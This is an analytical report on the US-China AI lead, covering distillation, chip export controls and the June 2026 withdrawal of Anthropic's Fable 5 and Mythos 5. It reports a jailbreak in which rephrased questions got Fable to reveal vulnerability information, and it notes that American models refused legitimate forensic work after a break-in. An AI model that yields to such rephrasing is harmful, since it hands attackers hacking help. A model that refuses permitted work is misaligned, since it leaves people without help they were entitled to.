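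Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. This fits the theory about distillation, but weaker general training would produce the same results.

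All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. American companies sometimes withhold their best models from the public for months, as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If Chinese companies release their best models sooner because they need attention and customers, the gap between the two countries' best models is wider than these comparisons show.

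The statistical uncertainty is also large. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2. On that range alone, K2.6 could be level with GPT-5.5 or more than eight months behind it. Some of the uncertainty affects all the scores together, so the comparison is probably more precise than the range suggests, but a one-month difference between two estimates means little.

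The evidence supports an American lead of about three to eight months. The lead is shortest on general benchmarks soon after a good Chinese release, and longest on private tests and long tasks. It isn't clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025, but cautioned that open-weight models had yet to match two large American advances in April 2026. For cyberattack risk, six or seven months is a better estimate than three. A company choosing a cheap customer service chatbot may find no difference between American and Chinese models.

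### How a lead leaks away

Chinese companies got some of their knowledge from papers and open-weight models that American companies published. DeepSeek, for example, built some of its smaller reasoning models on Meta's Llama. American companies now publish less about their best models, which has made the other ways of getting this knowledge more important.

People also carry knowledge when they change employers or return home. This is harder to prevent than it looks, because much of the talent did not come through the United States. A study by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

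Theft can also spread secrets that were never published. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Arbel and Tokson add that hackers have breached at least one major AI company and taken private information, and that other thefts may have gone unnoticed. They think AI models are easier to steal than nuclear secrets because the models are stored in networked, privately owned data centres.

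Distillation requires only access to a model. DeepSeek showed how effective it can be by distilling R1. It trained a mid-sized model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's solutions to problems, and the model then solved 73% of the problems in the mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead gave a similar model the kind of reinforcement learning it had used for R1-Zero, the training took much more compute and the model solved only 47%.

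In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within a day.

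Sixteen million exchanges would be a tiny part of the text developers use to train a large model from scratch, but they are 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek needed to pass on much of R1's skill at mathematics. The figures come from the company that says it was the victim, and they don't measure how much the copying improved any Chinese model.

Some Americans think copying explains most of China's progress. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* argues that Chinese developers closed the gap with the Communist Party's help, "often using highly suspicious means". In April 2026, a House committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where the China specialist Chan (2026) gave the testimony *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

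Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3. According to the commentator 佘, the company credits changes in the model's design and training, including a more efficient way of keeping track of long texts. 佘 adds that distillation can help a company catch up but not take the lead, and that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies tightened their defences.

That is decent evidence against the claim that Chinese companies can only copy. It is not conclusive, because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier, and nobody knows how well the new defences work. DeepSeek's R1 is stronger evidence, because the company published a method that others could try.

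This leakage makes an American lead hard to keep even without new laws, so a law that delayed American companies by a month or two might give up a lead they were already losing. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also have less to copy, but R1-Zero and K3 suggest that they would keep advancing on their own, though more slowly.

### Could a lead last?

Compute is the best reason to expect a lasting American lead. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American export controls on chips are one reason for the difference.

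More compute lets a company train larger models and run more experiments. It also lets the company serve more customers, as an article in Foreign Affairs points out, and their payments can finance the next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* therefore treats the long-term contest as more about economics than ability. It suggests that closed developers might pull ahead by continually training models on feedback from their users. Sheehan cites Anthropic's Mythos, which has extraordinary hacking abilities, as an example of what the American advantage in money and compute can produce.

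Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite this handicap. The leader has to run the experiments that fail as well as the one that succeeds, while a follower can copy what worked. Algorithms also keep improving, so a given level of ability takes less compute to reach each year. A tenfold advantage in compute can therefore produce a lead of months rather than years. That advantage should matter more if copying becomes harder or the next advances require far larger training runs.

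AI that speeds up AI research could change the gap more dramatically, because the first country to have it might move out of reach. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, arguing that technologies usually bring diminishing returns and that chips, factories and electricity would limit an AI that tried to improve itself. If they are right, a competitor would catch up soon after its own models began to improve themselves.

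Suppose American companies are six months ahead when their models become good enough to double the speed of research. By the time Chinese models are equally good, six months later, the American companies have made what used to be a year's worth of progress. Chinese companies are still six months behind, but those six months now contain twice as much progress. If each advance speeds up the next, the difference in ability keeps growing even though the gap in months stays the same. If returns diminish, as Arbel and Tokson expect, the difference shrinks.

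The example gives both countries the same boost, which may be too generous to China. AI researchers run on chips, and America's chips have about seven times the computing power of China's in total. If hardware is the limit, as Arbel and Tokson say, American companies would benefit first. They reply that China may have the advantage in energy, writing that in 2024 it added more generating capacity than "the entire U.S. grid". That is a large exaggeration, because China added around 430 gigawatts and the American grid has about 1,300. China is still building power stations much faster than the United States.

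Arbel and Tokson also question the value of a temporary lead. They argue that in an arms race without a finish line, a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. People who talk about winning the race rarely say they want any of these. Someone who expects AI to improve very quickly could answer that even a six-month lead might be enough to gain a decisive military advantage. Arbel and Tokson respond that hackers can't reach much of China's nuclear arsenal, and that using a superintelligent system before anyone knew how to control it would be reckless.

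A lead seems even less secure in business. Customers can switch between models fairly easily, and many care about price and speed as much as intelligence. A simulated attack that cost AISI about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. Chinese companies have had to economise because they have less compute, which has made their models attractive to people who don't need the best one.

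Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on enormous investment and on skills that engineers learn on the job. They think the way to keep an American lead in AI is through chip design, chipmaking equipment, data centres and power generation. A law that required safety tests for new models would not apply to any of the four.

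## American chip export controls and the compute gap

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Many people on both sides of the debate about domestic safety rules think these controls affect the American lead more than any safety rule would.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that frontier AI depends on energy, talent and compute, and that China lags meaningfully only in compute. China builds power stations much faster than the United States and produces far more science and engineering graduates. Washington can't prevent either, but it can refuse export licences. Chhabra called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China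 close the gap.

People in China also complain about the shortage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying the restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Sheehan, who worries much less than Anthropic about domestic regulation, likewise ranks compute well above policy in explaining who leads.

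### What the controls cover

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, began requiring licences to sell Chinese buyers chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. Its limits applied to chips that both calculated very fast and exchanged data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In October 2023 the bureau changed its limits to cover the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's processing power but plenty of memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them.

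The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July and later asked for 15% of the revenue. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra urged senators not to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which matches the H100's processing power and has more memory. Six days later, Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

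Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a company in Beijing could train a model on Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and that May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

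A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting compute. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledged. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, including any company with a Chinese parent. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies based in the United States.

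The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations. Networked data centres that work as a unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one customer's work between two linked buildings.

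Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences officials grant.

### How much compute China has

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's main 2026 chip has about a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Together, the differences in quantity and power give Nvidia roughly 25 times as much computing power. Anthropic cites a similar estimate that Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and will be 2% in 2027.

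Export controls are partly responsible for the gap. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese versions before 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making bigger chips and wiring 8,192 of them into a single system. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not until 2030, two years after Nvidia is likely to do the same. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until then.

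Chhabra had told the Senate that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many AI chips as China did. Somala and Bye's estimate from a year later puts Nvidia's output at only four times Huawei's. Huawei may have expanded quickly, or Chhabra's figure may have been too high.

Epoch AI has also compared individual data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The researchers counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that the four main buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the three buildings already operating had the processing power of about 81,000 H100s, around 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's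 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The plausible range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Even at the top of that range, one of China's largest AI sites is far smaller than the biggest American one. But two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, and a country can spread its chips over many sites, so this comparison is a weaker guide to total compute than the production figures are.

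Neither comparison includes foreign chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle. Rented capacity was equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. That forecast was published three weeks before the new rule. Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s by Somala and Bye's figures, so Chinese companies were renting more computing power abroad than Huawei could make in a year.

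Smuggling is much harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the servers cost $40,000 per chip, they would contain around 60,000 chips.

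### What losing rented chips would do

Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, a 12-month interval would halve Moonshot's rate of progress. It would then fall another six months behind American companies each year, provided they kept their pace.

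The estimate covers one company and assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not produce. Moonshot could also respond by making each release a bigger improvement or by renting Huawei's chips in China. Still, even half of this effect would be much larger than the likely effect of the American state laws, which would cause a slowdown of only about 13% even if all work stopped during every review.

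Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how different policies would change the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and revokes the H200 licences.

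| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking struggles | In 2030, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without strict enforcement, Rhodium's figure for 2027 would be about 6 times instead of 12. Suppose Chinese companies quadruple their training compute every year, as the earlier example assumed for an American company. Halving their supply would then set them back six months, or three if better algorithms also make each chip four times as useful every year. By this rough calculation, strict enforcement would add about three to six months to the American lead, compared with the delay of about four days that a $16 million compliance bill caused a company in the earlier example.

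By the same arithmetic, a sixfold advantage should already give the United States a lead of 8 to 16 months, but the measured lead is about 3 to 8 months. Chinese companies have probably made up much of the difference by copying. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A twelvefold advantage would give 11 to 22 months, so Anthropic's figure is plausible, but only if the copying mostly stops too.

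### What compute buys

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* paper had argued that most gains in AI had historically come from "simply using more" compute. Both statements can be true, because the *2028* paper covered more than a decade and Kaplan only recent years. But Kaplan's statement complicates the case for export controls, because it makes chips seem less decisive.

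Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's post. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in that first stage but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning, the technique behind o1 and DeepSeek's R1, accounts for much of the difference. The companies tested their models under different conditions, so small differences between scores don't mean much.

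China already has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. At 40% of their top speed, the chips at Horinger could finish one in about five weeks. Huawei's chips may be less efficient than that in practice, but even at half that speed the run would take ten weeks. Export controls therefore can't prevent a Chinese company from training a model as large as most of 2026's Claude models, if it knows how.

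The largest models may be different. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, used more.

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need chips to test new algorithms as well as to do the final training run. Most new ideas fail, so it helps to test many, and a company with ten times the compute can test many more. This is why Anthropic's *2028* paper calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it".

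According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that progress might speed up as AI takes over more work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. In that case, a country's total supply of chips would matter more than the size of its largest training run, because the supply limits how many AI systems it can run to do research.

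Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the training-compute threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, the level the EU uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient. For now, the state laws can hardly be slowing American companies much, since they don't cover many of the best models.

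### Should America sell chips to China?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, favour selling American chips to China. They argue that if Chinese companies can't buy these chips, they will buy from Huawei instead. Huawei would use the money to improve its chips, Chinese programmers would write software for them, and Huawei would eventually sell both the chips and the software abroad. If China keeps buying from Nvidia, in their view, its AI industry will depend on a supplier that Washington controls, and most of the world will keep using American technology.

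This is a serious argument, since controls that strengthened Huawei enough would defeat their own purpose. But if Huang is right that strict controls would make Chinese chipmaking succeed and sales would keep it weak, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy in Rhodium's scenarios, and strict controls would have given the United States a much larger advantage in the meantime. Huang's policy would look better only after 2030, if Huawei continued to catch up. People who expect the most important advances in AI within a few years therefore have more reason to prefer the controls than people who expect slower progress.

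Anthropic doubts that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. China launched its main programmes to replace foreign chips years before the controls began, and Rhodium notes that Beijing is still trying to do without American ones. Chhabra predicted that China would buy American chips only until it could make its own. He compared this to 5G, where he said Western technology filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies were strong enough to undercut their competitors.

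Selling chips also doesn't ensure that people use American models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American computing infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A customer in Jakarta who runs Kimi on Nvidia chips is using American technology in Huang's sense, but the answers and the censorship come from the Chinese model. So chip sales might keep Nvidia dominant without doing much to prevent a more authoritarian internet.

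Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, argues for a middle position in which America exports advanced compute, "just not to China". This is hard to enforce because a data centre in Malaysia can serve customers in Shanghai. The November rule tries to prevent this by making exporters find out who will use the chips, but it also makes American chips harder to buy in the countries where Washington hopes to compete with Huawei.

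Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip export controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and Chinese companies compete for foreign customers only in a small group of autocracies. In the second, the United States has done little. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China's government and companies have adopted AI faster, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across the developing world.

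In the second scenario, which is meant as a warning, the United States still has the better models, but China gains influence through price, adoption and infrastructure. This weakens the simple version of the argument against regulation, which assumes that China must overtake America before it can shape other countries' norms. It also means that a lead of a few months, roughly what the United States has now, would not be enough to prevent the outcome Anthropic fears.

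The paper also argues that export controls make domestic rules easier to adopt, a point that supporters of regulation can use. When companies are closely matched, they feel pressure to skip safety work, and governments hesitate to pass rules for fear of falling behind. A longer lead from export controls would relieve that pressure.

### Who gains, and who is against regulation

Both sides of the dispute have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, which brought it about $17 billion in revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that charge much less, so it benefits when they run short of compute. It also needs enormous numbers of chips, and fewer sales to China leave more for American buyers. But Anthropic has given up some revenue by refusing to serve companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever those companies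 operate.

Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China became a scandal in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after leaks about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) described the resignation as the collapse of his long effort to stay welcome in Washington, Taipei and Beijing. Rhodium cited reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. Sacks cast doubt on claims that the executive was a Chinese spy, and called Huang's departure a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. The episode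 shows how much influence a seller can have over the officials who decide whether chips can be sold to China, though it doesn't settle whether selling them is wise.

Export controls are a form of AI regulation, and they are stricter than the state laws. A company needs the government's permission to sell a controlled product, while none of the three state laws requires permission to release a model. Export controls have also cost an American company far more. When the administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use, about 280 times what the average large American company spent preparing for the GDPR.

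Some defenders of these controls oppose domestic AI rules, including Eric Schmidt, whose commission recommended tighter chip controls. In December 2025, the Trump administration tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and less than a year later it issued the rule on rented chips. Holding both positions is consistent if the only aim is to stay ahead, because export controls mainly slow China and domestic rules mainly slow America. But then people who hold both cannot object to a safety law merely because it is regulation. By the estimates above, a few weeks lost to safety testing would be small next to the months that a stricter chip policy could gain.

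The export law behind the chip controls also gives the government direct power over American AI companies' models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used that power to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models.

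## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic had to withdraw both models on a Friday evening and restored them 18 days later. No state safety law has affected a leading model so suddenly, so the episode is the closest thing to a test of how an abrupt American restriction affects the US lead over China and customers abroad. The administration that issued the order had hesitated only weeks earlier over even voluntary testing, out of concern that it might slow American companies.

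### From voluntary testing to a ban in ten days

The dispute began with Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. According to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, it reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that people had missed for decades. The White House responded with the executive order that Trump called off in May because he didn't want to put the US lead over China at risk, according to Sheehan.

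The version he signed on 2 June was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before even the limited release to partners.

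The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a supporting statute, and the order named none. Amodei wanted Congress to go further. In an essay that month, he argued that the government should have the power to block a frontier model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

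Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it safe for the public. Within days, at 5:21pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from letting any foreign national anywhere use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

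On 26 June Lutnick let a group of approved American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

### The government's reasons

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to media reports described by Fortune (2026), researchers at Amazon found that Fable would reveal information about software vulnerabilities if they rephrased a question, and Amazon reported this to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it had much to lose from the company's troubles. This makes its warning more credible than a competitor's would have been.

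In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. He said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said it had seen the technique reveal a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company doubted that any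 developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

The government had a serious reason to act even if Anthropic was right about those particular vulnerabilities. If rephrasing a question unlocked a little of Mythos's ability, a foreign intelligence service might have found a way to unlock much more. Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general sale, and a company is poorly placed to judge whether its own product should stay on the market. The pressure also led to a new safeguard. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that, before the models returned, Anthropic added a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts to exploit software.

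But the order did not fit the danger well. A ban based on nationality would not stop an American criminal. If GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic said, withdrawing only Anthropic's models would not stop attackers from finding them. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The Pentagon had also been fighting Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. That makes it hard to tell how far security explains the decision.

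### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for exports of sensitive technology. Under the department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. By sending an "is informed" letter, officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. They had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

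According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought Mythos's known abilities gave some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but found no precedent for using the second power to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians.

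The harder legal question is whether someone who queries a model and reads its answer has received an export. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The same gap let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

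The department could argue that access to a model gives away the underlying technology because users can distill it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Under export rules, showing a finished program to a foreigner in America doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, which is that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

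Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its customer Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

### A licensing system in practice

OpenAI's next release suggested that the new policy extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

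*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system. Conner explains the reasoning more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner argues that officials were acting as a licensing agency would, deciding what standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it, and that the treatment of Anthropic was an implied threat to any company that refused. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same power to favour friends or punish critics.

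Some people on the right reached a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, argues that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret, and they had still not published it in mid-October. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework.

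A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best models in an evening can hardly treat a government request to delay a release as optional, although the government could answer that OpenAI agreed to the delay and that Trump's order expressly rules out compulsory licences. "Licensing" fairly describes the government's control over releases, but companies lack the published criteria and the way to appeal that an ordinary licensing law would give them.

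### What happened to customers

Legion says its business suffered significantly when its Canadian teams lost access to the models. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it might collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to help it comply with the order. The firm advised businesses outside the United States to check their contracts and prepare to lose access suddenly.

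Competitors saw an opportunity. The day after the withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as a model that any business in any country could run on its own computers. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, the American military supplier, urged its customers to seek "AI sovereignty", meaning AI they could run without depending on a foreign government or supplier.

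Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who collected these examples in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that "none of this was coincidence". That may be true of the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to build, so Z.ai must have been preparing it long before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The examples show what companies thought foreign customers wanted to hear, rather than what those customers did.

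A letter from five Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), adds that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the withdrawal. The letter doesn't name the company, but if it was Z.ai, investors were also reacting to a new model. The letter also describes a company that had to use a Chinese model in July to investigate a break-in, because American models refused to help with the forensic work. Those refusals resulted from the models' safeguards, not the June order.

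Neither the senators nor Graylin and Rosenwasser say how many customers left Anthropic because of the withdrawal, but the company's revenue is an indirect measure. According to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July 2026. It might have grown even faster without the withdrawal, and fast growth in America could hide losses abroad. Still, customers did not leave in large numbers. In October Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The next month investors bought its shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock market flotation ever.

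Most of the stronger statements about harm were predictions. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand foreign sales to Chinese companies. Fortune's report suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, and that foreign customters might drift towards domestic alternatives. The prediction about OpenAI looks wrong, because the company previewed GPT-5.6 ten days later and had released GPT-6 Astra by October. The effect on foreign customers is harder to judge. Graylin and Rosenwasser say lost trust will be hard to rebuild, and point out that more customers were choosing Chinese open-weight models. But that trend began in late 2024, so it would probably have continued without the June order.

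The prediction about trust is still plausible. Large organisations sign long contracts and take months to replace software, so a customer that lost confidence in June might not leave until 2027. The administration seems to have seen the danger. Axios reported that, within a week of the order, Lutnick was leading talks at the G7 summit about expanding access to advanced models.

### Did the lead change?

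The 18-day withdrawal probably made almost no difference to the technical lead. Eighteen days is a tenth of a six-month lead, and losing access to a finished model would have set Anthropic back less than losing 18 days of research, because it still had its chips, its data and what it had learned from building Fable and Mythos. Raschka measures the gap from the day a model first became available, so a later withdrawal doesn't affect that measurement.

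The ban on foreign employees using the models could have slowed research. Graylin and Rosenwasser say such a ban locks most engineers at American companies out of their employers' best models, since up to 70% of the leading companies' technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because the ban did not apply to immigrants who had become citizens or permanent residents. If half of Anthropic's researchers were affected and each worked at half speed for the two weeks before Lutnick exempted them, the company would have lost about three and a half days of research.

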